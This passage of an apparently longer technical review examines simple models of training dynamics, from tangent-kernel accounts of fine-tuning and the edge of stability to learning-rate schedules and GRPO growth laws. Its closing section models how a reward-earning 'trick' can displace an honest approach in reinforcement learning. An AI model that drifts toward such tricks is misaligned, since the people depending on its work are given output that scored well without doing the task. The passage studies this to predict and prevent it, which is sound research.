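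Fine-tuning also spreads the change over a huge number of parameters, so each one can move very little. Kowsher and Chen (2026) rely on this in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, where they save memory by using a model's starting kernel to choose which token positions receive gradients. They found that the weights of Llama-3-8B drifted by less than 0.011 on average during fine-tuning. But this does not prove that the kernel stays fixed, because many tiny movements can add up in the kernel as well as in the outputs.

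### Constant kernel, constant direction, stable ranking

Claims that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel vary in strength. If every entry of the kernel keeps its starting value, a linear model built before training predicts the outputs throughout the run.

If the kernel's direction is constant but its size changes, all its entries grow or shrink by the same factor. Under gradient flow, the outputs then pass through the same values in the same order as with a constant kernel, but at a different speed.

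A stable ranking is weaker still. It means only that if training on one example affects a second example more than a third at the start, it continues to do so. The sizes of the effects can change by any amount that preserves this order. A ranking by size alone also omits whether each output rises or falls.

### Fourteen language tasks

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues ran the first broad test of the constant kernel in language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Most training sets had 16 or 64 examples per class, and training took at least 1,024 steps.

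The researchers applied three criteria. A classifier built from the starting kernel had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. A linear approximation around the starting parameters had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Finally, the kernel's entries had to change, on average, by less than twice their starting size. By their count, eight tasks consistently met all three criteria.

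The last criterion is lenient, and the researchers say they set the thresholds by hand. With plain gradient descent and 64 examples per class, the kernel's entries changed by 37% on average in one film-review task and by 104% in a task that separates subjective from objective sentences. Entries near zero can inflate this average, and it would also rise if all entries grew by the same factor. Still, the starting kernel could match fine-tuning's accuracy even when the kernel did not stay strictly constant during training.

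The prompt made a large difference. A prompt such as "It was ___" turns a review task into filling in a blank with "great" or "terrible", which resembles the pretraining task. The alternative is to attach a new output layer. The table gives accuracy on one film-review dataset with 16 examples per class.

| Set-up | Fine-tuned model | Starting kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Blank with the prompt "It was" | 89.0% | 88.3% |
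| Blank with no added words | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| New output layer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Removing the words barely changed the fine-tuned model's performance but lowered the kernel's by ten points. A model's final accuracy therefore does not show whether its starting kernel could have predicted that accuracy.

Malladi and colleagues prove that features stay fixed during fine-tuning in the infinite-width limit if, with a suitable prompt, wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning. The loss gradient with respect to the outputs then shrinks towards zero, so training changes little. A new output layer breaks this assumption because it starts without the pretrained model's predictions for the task.

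The evidence for the assumption is weak. From RoBERTa-base to its larger version, the average gradient fell from 0.32 to 0.25 on one film-review task but rose from 0.43 to 0.46 on the subjectivity task, where the kernel had done well. The larger model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width.

### Where the constant kernel failed

Five tasks consistently failed the test: classifying questions by type, judging the polarity of short phrases, and three tasks about whether one text follows from or answers another. On classifying questions, with 16 examples per class, the fine-tuned model scored 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to the prompts. For example, the prompt for classifying questions is just a colon, and placing "Maybe" between two sentences is often ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it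 after seeing the results.

SNLI, one of the three tasks on pairs of texts, is harder to explain. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 49.8%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. With 64 examples per class, Adam fine-tuning raised this to 76.9%, but the linear approximation reached only 56.9%. The kernel's entries changed by 62% on average, which is well within the threshold, so a modest average change in the kernel does not guarantee that a linear approximation will work.

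More data could also widen the gap. On a paraphrase task, the fine-tuned model beat the kernel by 0.5 points with 16 examples per class, 3.6 with 64 and 8.5 with 512. On the film reviews in the table, the gap was still only one point with 512 examples. The approximation failed in another way on news topics, where the kernel could solve the task but the best Adam runs did not behave linearly. The researchers suspect that the learning rate was too high for the approximation, even though it gave the best accuracy.

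### A kernel for Adam

The usual tangent kernel describes plain gradient descent, but developers mostly fine-tune language models with Adam or its variants. Early in training with a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. If $a$ and $b$ are the parameter gradients of two outputs, Malladi and colleagues show that the effect on the first output of training the second depends on

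$$a\cdot\operatorname{sign}(b) \quad\text{instead of}\quad a\cdot b .$$

This kernel is not symmetric. Suppose two outputs have gradients $a = (2, -1)$ and $b = (1, 3)$. Their inner product is −1, so under plain gradient descent, raising either output lowers the other. Under sign descent, raising the second output also raises the first, since $a\cdot\operatorname{sign}(b) = 1$, but raising the first lowers the second, since $b\cdot\operatorname{sign}(a) = -2$. Arguments that influence is equal in both directions, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used to explain forgetting, can therefore fail under Adam.

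Sign descent trained RoBERTa about as well as Adam, which supports the approximation for short runs but not for longer ones. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

They also prove that, for plain gradient descent, LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. LoRA starts with a random matrix that projects the gradients into fewer dimensions, and random projections nearly preserve inner products. The proof assumes that full fine-tuning already follows a fixed kernel. Subliminal learning disappeared when Nief and colleagues switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, so their experiments evidently did not meet all of these conditions.

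### A kernel that changes size but hardly turns

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used larger models to test the weaker claim that the kernel's direction stays constant. They treated the kernels before and after each epoch as two lists of numbers and computed the cosine between them. A cosine of 1 means the kernel has changed only in size.

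The cosine was usually above 0.99 for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B when trained with LoRA for ten epochs on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. It was similarly high in two other models, the smaller with 1.5 billion parameters, and under full fine-tuning. In 50-epoch runs on financial text, it stayed above 0.997 at ordinary learning rates.

The exceptions included one LoRA run of Llama-3-8B, in which the cosine was 0.959 after the first epoch and 0.999 after the second, and full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, which lowered the cosine to 0.985. At a learning rate of 0.02, a hundred times the usual one in these tests, training diverged and left no kernel to measure.

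The researchers use the stable direction to derive a rescaled time. Let

$$c(t) = \frac{\langle K_t, K_0\rangle}{\|K_0\|^2}, \qquad u(t) = \int_0^t c(\tau)\,d\tau ,$$

where $c(t)$ measures how much the kernel has grown along its starting direction. If the kernel doubles in size without turning, one unit of training time does the work of two. In the network $f = uv$, the kernel is a single number and cannot turn, so rescaling time turns the frozen-kernel curve into the exact S-shaped one.

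When the kernel turns, the rescaled equation is only approximate. If the cosine never falls below $1-\epsilon$, the error in the rate of change is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ times the product of the learning rate, the size of the starting kernel and the size of the loss gradient. This factor is about 4% for a cosine of 0.999, 14% for 0.99 and 30% for 0.959.

Wang and colleagues also built classifiers from the starting kernel of Llama-3-8B. In all three domains, these were at least 90% as accurate as the fine-tuned model. On the legal task, the kernel classifier scored 54.5% and the fine-tuned model 52.4%, but this result is less impressive than it looks because fine-tuning on 1,000 legal examples had lowered the model's accuracy from 58.9%.

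### Why a cosine of 0.99 can be too low for preference training

The bound compares the error with the size of the whole kernel, but preference training depends on small differences between the kernel's entries. Suppose the kernel for a preferred and a rejected answer changes during training as follows:

$$K_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 \\ 0.95 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad K_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.05 \\ 1.05 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

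The cosine between these matrices is 0.999. At the start, a DPO step changes the preferred answer's log-probability by $C(1 - 0.95) = +0.05C$. Later it changes it by $C(1 - 1.05) = -0.05C$, so the preferred answer switches from gaining probability to losing it, and the margin grows only a third as fast. The two answers' gradients start with a cosine of 0.87, typical of the values Yuan and colleagues measured, so such near-cancellation may be common.

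Jian and colleagues saw this kind of switch in a small Qwen model. The preferred answer's term changed sign, which could not have happened if the kernel for the two log-probabilities had kept its direction exactly. The kernel for the logits could still have kept its direction, because the log-probability kernel also contains a softmax factor that changes whenever the probabilities do.

The measurements by Wang and colleagues also do not cover the two answers in a preference pair. Their kernel sums the contributions of all outputs into one entry for each pair of inputs, and they trained their models on single answers.

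### Penalizing distance from the starting model

Developers can also push fine-tuning towards the linear regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2 .$$

The penalty pulls the parameters back towards their starting values $\theta_0$. For squared loss, the researchers prove that the penalty limits how far the parameters can move, however long training lasts. They also bound the gap between the model's outputs and those of a linearized model, but this bound grows with training time.

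They tested the method on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW, which the theorems do not cover. The table gives results for judging whether sentences are grammatical and for judging the sentiment of film reviews.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Grammar: output gap | Grammar: accuracy | Reviews: output gap | Reviews: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
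| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 reduced the gap by 24% on grammar and 17% on reviews with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger penalty brought the model closer to linear but made it less accurate. On reviews, the gap was larger with a mild penalty than with none, even though the mild penalty kept the parameters much closer to their starting values.

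Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then tried to predict performance from the starting kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, with a small constant added to each. They computed it from only 32 training examples, then trained for ten epochs. When they trained the same layers on four tasks, the condition numbers were 2,320, 451, 39 and 10, and the accuracies were 73.3%, 83.6%, 88.2% and 89.5%. Accuracy was higher whenever the condition number was lower, but these are only four tasks, and they differ in much besides their kernels.

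Choosing which layers to train would be a more useful application. Ranking four choices of layers by condition number gave the correct order on one dataset of film reviews but not on another, where the accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points.

The theory also does not explain the correlation across tasks. The smallest eigenvalue was usually close to zero, so the condition number mostly reflected the largest eigenvalue. In the paper's bounds on training error, increasing the largest eigenvalue lowers the minimum possible error and barely changes the maximum. The bounds therefore do not imply that fine-tuning should go worse on tasks with larger condition numbers.

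### Stable rankings of influence

Ren and Sutherland's account of how effects build up over many steps depends only on a stable ranking of those effects, though a constant kernel would also be sufficient. To check that the ranking is stable, they computed the kernel of their digit classifier on 20 images of each digit throughout 1,000 epochs. The kernel's size changed a lot, but after the first 30 or so epochs, which were messy, the ranking of how strongly training on one digit affected the others was fairly stable.

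The full kernel required too much computation for language models. Ren and Sutherland instead divided the measured change in log-probabilities by the sizes of the softmax factor and the loss gradient, which gives a lower bound on the size of the kernel. They tracked this bound for a dozen types of answer during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and report that the relative values were fairly stable. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment provides, since a lower bound can stay steady while the kernel changes. The bound also has no sign, and although they tracked the direction of the changes separately, the kernel is supposed to explain those changes.

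Wang and colleagues used rankings to select training data. They first narrowed 1.8 million general examples by text similarity, then chose the 9,000 with the strongest average coupling to 1,000 examples from a specialist field. Llama-3-8B averaged 76.6% on eight tests after training on this mixture, against 74.3% with random general examples and 74.9% with the best rival method. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 78.6%, 72.9% and 77.7%. The method works if the starting kernel ranks examples roughly correctly, even if it doesn't predict any outputs accurately.

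The table shows what each set of experiments covered.

| Study | Models | Training | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | 125 million parameters | 16 to 512 examples per class | Constant kernel |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 to 8 billion | 10 to 50 epochs | Constant direction |
| Rahimi Afzal and colleagues | 125 million | 10 epochs | Closeness to a linearized model |
| Ren and Sutherland | Digit classifier; 410 million to 2.8 billion | 1,000 epochs; 5,000 examples | Stable ranking |

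Explanations of preference training differ in how stable they need the kernel to be. The two-by-two equations for a single step don't need it to be stable, because they use only the current kernel. A stable ranking is enough to explain why some paraphrases lose probability faster than others, provided the direction of the effect is known. Predicting from the start whether a preferred answer will end up more or less likely would require much more stability, because the kernel's direction would have to preserve small differences between its entries. None of these experiments shows that for preference pairs.

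### Fixed coupling is still coupling

A constant kernel can have large off-diagonal entries. Kowsher and Chen measured the effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue) of kernels between inputs. If the inputs did not affect one another and had equally long gradients, the effective rank would equal the number of inputs. In models from 125 million to 8 billion parameters, it was between 1.5 and 5.2 at every token position and dataset size they tested. Strong coupling is a likely cause of these low values, though a few inputs with very long gradients could also produce them.

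Wang and colleagues found that, within a single input, the gradients of different output dimensions had an average cosine of only about 0.02. This is weak evidence for treating the two answers in a preference pair as independent, because they are often similar, whereas most pairs of output dimensions have little to do with each other. Small couplings also add up. With 1,000 outputs, equally long gradients and an average cosine of 0.02, the off-diagonal entries would sum to about 20 times the diagonal ones.

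The success of a frozen kernel therefore supports a linear model that keeps the whole matrix, but not a two-variable model that replaces the matrix with the identity. If the starting kernel in the preference example stayed fixed, each DPO step would raise the preferred answer's log-probability by $0.05C$ and widen the margin by $0.3C$, whereas the two-variable model in log-probabilities predicts increases of $C$ and $2C$.

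## Step size: simple models that matched real training runs

The tangent kernel approximates the effect of a small training step, but developers often use steps too large for the approximation to hold. Models with one or two variables have worked unusually well in this setting. Researchers have used them to predict when large steps make training unstable and how it recovers.

### The one-variable quadratic

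Near a minimum, a smooth loss looks roughly like a parabola. With a single parameter $x$, curvature $a$ and a minimum at zero, the loss is $\tfrac12 a x^2$, and gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta a)\,x_t .$$

If the curvature is above $1/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum. The step still lands closer than it started as long as the curvature is below $2/\eta$, but above that it lands further away on the other side, and the swings grow without limit. For a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, $2/\eta$ is 20. With the curvature fixed at 20, a rate of 0.09 multiplies the signed distance from the minimum by −0.8 at each step, and a rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2.

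With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, movement along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows a separate one-variable equation, so the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable.

Coupling between outputs affects this threshold. For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian and the tangent kernel have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For the earlier pair of inputs with coupling 0.8, the largest eigenvalue is 1.8, so training diverges at learning rates above 1.11. Ignoring the coupling gives a limit of 2, which would wrongly predict convergence at a rate of 1.5.

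### Real networks at the threshold

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues compared this prediction with real networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data. While training was stable, the sharpness tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening.

In one run, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images at a learning rate of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew as the quadratic predicts. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. The network then recovered and continued to learn, whereas on a quadratic the swings would have kept growing. Its sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and its loss rose on some steps but fell over long periods. Cohen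 and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

The quadratic also predicted how the threshold would move. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness rose further until it reached the new threshold. With a common form of momentum, where each step includes a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one, the quadratic's threshold is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, and the sharpness in training runs levelled off there.

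A low enough learning rate keeps a network below the edge of stability but makes training slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate and 1,000 at a higher, unstable one. When a standard image classifier was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping such a network below the stability threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

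### A second variable: the sharpness itself

The quadratic cannot explain the recovery because its curvature never changes. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, make the curvature a second variable. Let $x_t$ be the displacement along the sharpest direction, measured from a reference point, and let $y_t$ be the sharpness minus $2/\eta$. Their simplified equations are

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta x_t^2}{2}\right).$$

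The first equation is the one-variable quadratic with curvature $2/\eta + y_t$. In the second, $\alpha = -\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness $S$ as it lowers the loss $L$. The coefficient $\beta = \|\nabla S\|^2$ measures how strongly the swings push $S$ back down.

This push comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero in a quadratic. At a displacement of $x$ along the sharpest direction, the gradient of the loss contains an extra term, $\tfrac12 x^2\nabla S$, so a step against the gradient also moves towards lower sharpness. Because this term depends on $x^2$, swings in both directions have the same effect.

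The two forces balance when the sharpness is $2/\eta$ and the size of the swings is $\sqrt{2\alpha/\beta}$. If training starts away from this balance, the equations produce a cycle. The table shows one cycle for $\eta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, starting at the threshold with swings a tenth of their balanced size. The step numbers are approximate.

| Step | Swing size, relative to balance | Sharpness | What happens next |
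|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 200.0 | Sharpness rises and the swings grow |
| 220 | 1.0 | 201.9 | Sharpness falls, but the swings still grow |
| 290 | 2.5 | 200.0 | Sharpness falls and the swings shrink |
| 360 | 1.0 | 198.1 | Sharpness rises, but the swings still shrink |
| 580 | 0.1 | 200.0 | The cycle repeats |

Swings of size $x$ add about $x^2/\eta$ to the loss, so the loss spikes around step 290. After a change of variables, the equations become a standard predator-prey model. The swings are the predators and sharpness is the prey, so the swings grow when sharpness is high and then reduce it.

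For real networks, Damian and colleagues use a fuller version whose coefficients change during training. They calculate these coefficients along a reference path, which gradient descent would follow if the sharpness could not exceed $2/\eta$. They tested the predictions on two small image classifiers and a two-layer transformer that classified film reviews by sentiment, all trained with squared error. The predictions closely matched the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the reference path. After a few cycles, the swings settled at the predicted balance. The simplified equations don't predict this settling because, with constant coefficients, they repeat the same cycle forever.

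The account has several limits. It assumes that the sharpness would keep rising if the swings didn't stop it. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that this happens only when the sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective learning rate lets it increase. The account also allows for only one unstable direction, so Damian and colleagues stopped each run when the second-largest eigenvalue reached $1.9/\eta$. Some runs, especially those with logistic loss, needed a generalized version that includes the measured shape of the loss along the sharpest direction. Finally, the proof covers only a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\sqrt\alpha)$. The length of a cycle scales in roughly the same way, so the proof does not cover a whole training run.

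### A minimal example

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, looked for the simplest loss that ends training with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$, as deep networks often do. They chose

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac14\,(1-x^2y^2)^2,$$

which describes a network that multiplies four weights, with the weights equal in pairs. The loss is zero along the curve $xy = 1$, which is sharper at some points than at others.

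Let $b = xy - 1$ be the distance from the curve, and let $a$ be the position along it, with $a = 0$ where the sharpness is exactly $2/\eta$ and positive values where it is higher. Over two steps, so that the back-and-forth movement cancels,

$$a'' \approx a - 4\,\eta^{3/2}\,b^2, \qquad b'' \approx b + 8\sqrt\eta\,ab - 16\,b^3 .$$

While $a$ is positive, $b$ tends to grow, and any nonzero $b$ pushes $a$ down towards flatter minima. The cubic term keeps $b$ small, so $a$ falls slowly, and the swings die out soon after $a$ passes zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that the final sharpness lies between $2/\eta - 20\eta/3$ and $2/\eta$. The proof requires a learning rate below one eight-millionth, but their simulations at a rate of 0.2 ended close to $2/\eta$ from many starting points.

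The product of only two weights, with loss $(1-xy)^2$, behaves differently because its two-step equations lack the cubic term. Larger swings carry $a$ well past zero, and training ends at a distinctly flatter minimum. Zhu and colleagues saw the same overshoot in a two-layer linear network. So choosing the right two variables is not enough if the equations omit an important term.

They also trained a five-layer network on 50 photographs at a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness ended at 199.97, just below the threshold of 200. Near the end of training, the weights moved almost entirely within a plane, along a parabola like the one in the example. The match is close, but the researchers had chosen a two-class task so that a single direction would dominate.

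The example explains where training ends better than how it reaches the edge. The theorem covers starting points near minima that are too sharp, from which training moves towards flatter ones. Elsewhere the two weights can move chaotically, and the boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge is a fractal. A two-variable model can therefore be hard to use for forecasting even when it is exact.

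### Averaging out the swings

Real networks often have several unstable directions at once. With $k$ of them, the detailed motion involves on the order of $k^2$ interacting quantities and is often chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) predict the average path rather than the individual swings.

With one unstable direction, the displacement $x$ averages to zero, but $x^2$ does not. The averaged weights $w$ therefore follow

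$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. If training would otherwise raise the sharpness above $2/\eta$, only one value of $\sigma^2$ keeps it there. That value is $2\alpha/\beta$, the square of the balanced swing size in the two-variable account. When there are several unstable directions, a matrix of variances and covariances takes the place of $\sigma^2$. Below the threshold, the extra term vanishes and the equation reduces to gradient flow.

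The researchers call this smooth path a central flow. They tested it on six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and Mamba. The tasks were classifying small images and sorting sequences. They derived flows for gradient descent, for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and for a simpler version of RMSProp with one step size for all parameters.

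Each central flow started from the same weights as the real run and then ran independently of it. In most settings it stayed close to the real weights, while gradient flow drifted away. The central flows also predicted the smoothed loss, the size of the swings and the network's outputs on individual examples.

A central flow follows every weight and simplifies only the oscillation, so it is not a small model. Cohen and colleagues point out that even the simplest case needs three variables, one each for the swings, the sharpness and movement in all the remaining directions. The equations in $x$ and $y$ describe motion around a path but cannot determine the path, and most of the long-term reduction in the loss happens along it.

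The predictions become less accurate as the learning rate rises. At very high rates, real training can diverge when the flow does not. Large spikes also make the flow less accurate, as do components with sharp corners such as ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. The predictions fail more often with cross-entropy than with squared error. This matters for preference training because the DPO loss is a logistic loss, a type of cross-entropy. The theory also leaves out momentum and random batches of data, and calculating the flows takes so much computation that the tests used only small networks.

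### Differences from the preference-training plane

Damian and colleagues chose their variables by working out what governs the network's motion. On a quadratic loss, a push along the sharpest direction moves the weights only in that direction. When third-order terms are included, that movement then changes the sharpness. The model is therefore approximately closed, meaning that the current values of its variables are nearly enough to predict their next values. The two probabilities in preference training are not guaranteed to have this property.

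The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also computed from the network. They are inner products of parameter gradients, calculated in the same way as entries of the tangent kernel. The preference-training plane instead uses values that depend on the choice of axes.

A third difference is that the researchers made numerical forecasts and compared them with training runs. They measured their coefficients along a separately calculated reference path, whereas Jian and colleagues' equations for preference training relied on gradients measured during the run itself.

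The edge of stability may also be an easier problem than preference training. A few very sharp directions dominate it, and feedback pulls the sharpness back towards a known value. Preference training can depend on small differences between kernel entries, and no similar feedback corrects errors in them.

### Tests in language-model pretraining

Cai, Huang and colleagues tested the quadratic on much larger networks in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026). They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, mostly of language models with 43 to 787 million parameters trained with AdamW. Random batches shift the stability threshold, so the researchers had to find it by simulation. At each checkpoint, they replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation and trained on that at several learning rates.

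At many checkpoints, the quadratic was stable at the learning rate in use but diverged at a slightly higher one. In one example, it diverged at 1.2 times the actual rate. Real training was therefore close to the threshold, as in the small networks.

This was not true of every run. Training could leave the edge when the learning rate fell, and after a large enough drop it did not return. Runs with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 spent more of their time at the edge than runs with a batch size of 256, and with small enough batches the effect disappeared. A run with a peak learning rate of 0.04 was beyond the edge, averaging about ten times the estimated threshold. Runs at such high rates finished with a higher loss but did not diverge, whereas the quadratic would have.

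Cai and colleagues also found that the quadratic approximation fails when the loss curves downwards in some directions. The approximation then falls without limit, and gradient descent on it diverges at any learning rate. They found such directions throughout language-model training, although after the early phase the downward curvature was at most about a tenth as strong as the largest upward curvature. They had to cancel the downward curvature before they could test for the usual threshold.

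The optimizer also matters. In the one-variable quadratic, three things happen together at the threshold: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and training is on the border between stable and unstable. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters using Muon without momentum. Muon adjusts each weight matrix's gradient so that its main directions have nearly equal strength. Training reached the point where a step leaves the expected loss unchanged, but successive steps were far from exact opposites, and a measure of sharpness adapted to Muon reached its own threshold later. The quadratic's three signs of instability therefore need to be measured separately. The paper also cites a 2026 report of behaviour like the edge of stability under AdamW in models with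 up to 7 billion parameters.

### A convex model of learning-rate schedules

Developers usually change the learning rate during training according to a schedule. A cosine schedule lowers it along a cosine curve. Another common schedule keeps it constant for most of the run, then reduces it to zero in a cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly.

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a formula for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, reproduces these patterns. It bounds how far the loss can be above the target at the end of training:

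$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{D^2A}{\gamma} + \gamma\,G^2B .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the base learning rate, which the schedule scales up or down. $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the target, and $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. $A$ and $B$ depend only on the schedule and the length of the run. The best base rate is $(D/G)\sqrt{A/B}$. Nobody knows $D$ or $G$ for a real language model, but they cancel in the ratio of the best rates for two schedules.

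The formula reproduces the sudden drop during cooldown and predicts that the best base rate for the cosine schedule is about twice that for the constant schedule with cooldown. It also predicts that the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length, so it falls by 29% with each doubling, not far from the 22% in Zhou and colleagues' fitted formula.

Some of these patterns were already known, so new schedules provide a stronger test. Schaipp and colleagues tuned the learning rate for runs of 50,000 steps, then extended training to 100,000 or 200,000 steps. Following the theory, they lowered the rate after 40,000 steps, to 52.5% of its original value for the shorter extension and 37.5% for the longer one. In Llama-type models with 124 and 210 million parameters, this reduced the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the original rate until cooldown.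 Matching that gain at the original rate would have taken about 6% more training in the shorter run and 7% more in the longer one.

The theory can also transfer a learning rate from one schedule to another, much as μP transfers it across widths. It predicted that changing from a cooldown over the last 20% of training to a steady decline over the whole run would double the best base learning rate. Tests on the 124-million-parameter model matched this prediction almost perfectly. The run with the steady decline finished with a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with the shorter cooldown.

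It is unclear why the theory works so well. It assumes a convex loss, which language models do not have, and it describes stochastic gradient descent, while the models were trained with AdamW. The match also depends on using a bound for the final step, because a standard bound on the best step so far does not resemble real loss curves. The sudden drop appears in the formula only if the gradients do not shrink to zero. Schaipp and colleagues reproduced the drop without a neural network by running gradient descent on a convex problem with two parameters.

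## Reinforcement learning: predicting which behaviours spread

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never tries, so predicting which behaviours will spread requires knowing how common each one is at the start as well as how much reward it earns. Researchers have built models with a few variables to make these predictions, often because they worry about behaviours that nobody meant to reward.

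Much of this work concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training pushes each answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage.

### Two behaviours and two growth laws

Suppose every answer shows either behaviour A or behaviour B, and A earns 1 more reward than B. Let $p$ be A's share of the answers. If each behaviour has its own logit, the expected reward is $p$ plus a constant, and its derivatives with respect to the two logits are $p(1-p)$ and $-p(1-p)$. Following the gradient therefore widens the gap between the logits at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. A small change in the gap changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

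$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

A rare behaviour gains probability slowly here. It contributes little to the average reward, so the gradient on its logit is small, and the softmax then turns a change in that logit into an even smaller change in probability.

Evolutionary theory has a different equation for the same situation. In the replicator equation, each type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. With reward as fitness, this gives

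$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p).$$

The table shows how long A takes to reach a share of one half.

| Starting share | Two free logits | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 9.2 |

The units of time are arbitrary, so changing the learning rate could make the two forecasts agree for any one starting share, but not for all of them at once. If they matched at a starting share of 1%, the time predicted by the free-logit model would still be about 46 times as long as that predicted by the replicator equation at 0.01%.

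Both equations describe the same two behaviours with the same rewards, but, as in preference training, they measure distance differently and so have different kernels. For the log-odds of A, the free-logit model has a constant kernel of 2, while the replicator equation requires a kernel of $1/(p(1-p))$, which is about 101 when A's share is 1%. A real network's kernel can differ from both. If the two logits have parameter gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, the kernel is 0.2, and A takes ten times as long to spread as in the free-logit model.

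GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the forecast again. If the groups are large and the behaviour alone determines the reward, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it shortens the time A takes to grow from a 1% share to one half to about 9.8 units, down from 54. Chance matters more in small groups. When A's share is 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no example of A, and the model learns nothing about A from those groups.

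### Rich-get-richer effects

The research group Geodesic uses a model of this kind to argue that a language model's condition before reinforcement learning can affect which behaviours it ends up with. Each of three possible actions has its own logit, and the gradient changes logit $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ the current average. If two actions share the highest reward, the likelier one gets the larger push, which makes it likelier still. Geodesic proves that the ratio between their probabilities always increases.

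Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1 and start with shares of 20% and 10%, while a third earns nothing and starts with 70%. By the time the third action's share has fallen to 1%, the first two have shares of about 92.5% and 6.5%. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, even though both earn the same reward.

The rich-get-richer effect disappears under the replicator equation. Two actions with the same reward grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays at two to one, and they end at 66% and 33%. The effect therefore comes from the softmax and its free logits rather than from selection by reward itself. Geodesic notes that the exact behaviour depends on the parameterization and lists others as a topic for further work.

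In a second example, an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.8, while a trick always earns 1. If both start equally likely, the trick wins. If the trick starts out rare enough, the honest approach spreads first, but longer training eventually replaces it with the trick. While nearly all attempts still fail, the honest action's logit grows faster if that action is more than 25% likelier than the trick. Under the replicator equation, the trick would become more likely relative to the honest action from the first step.

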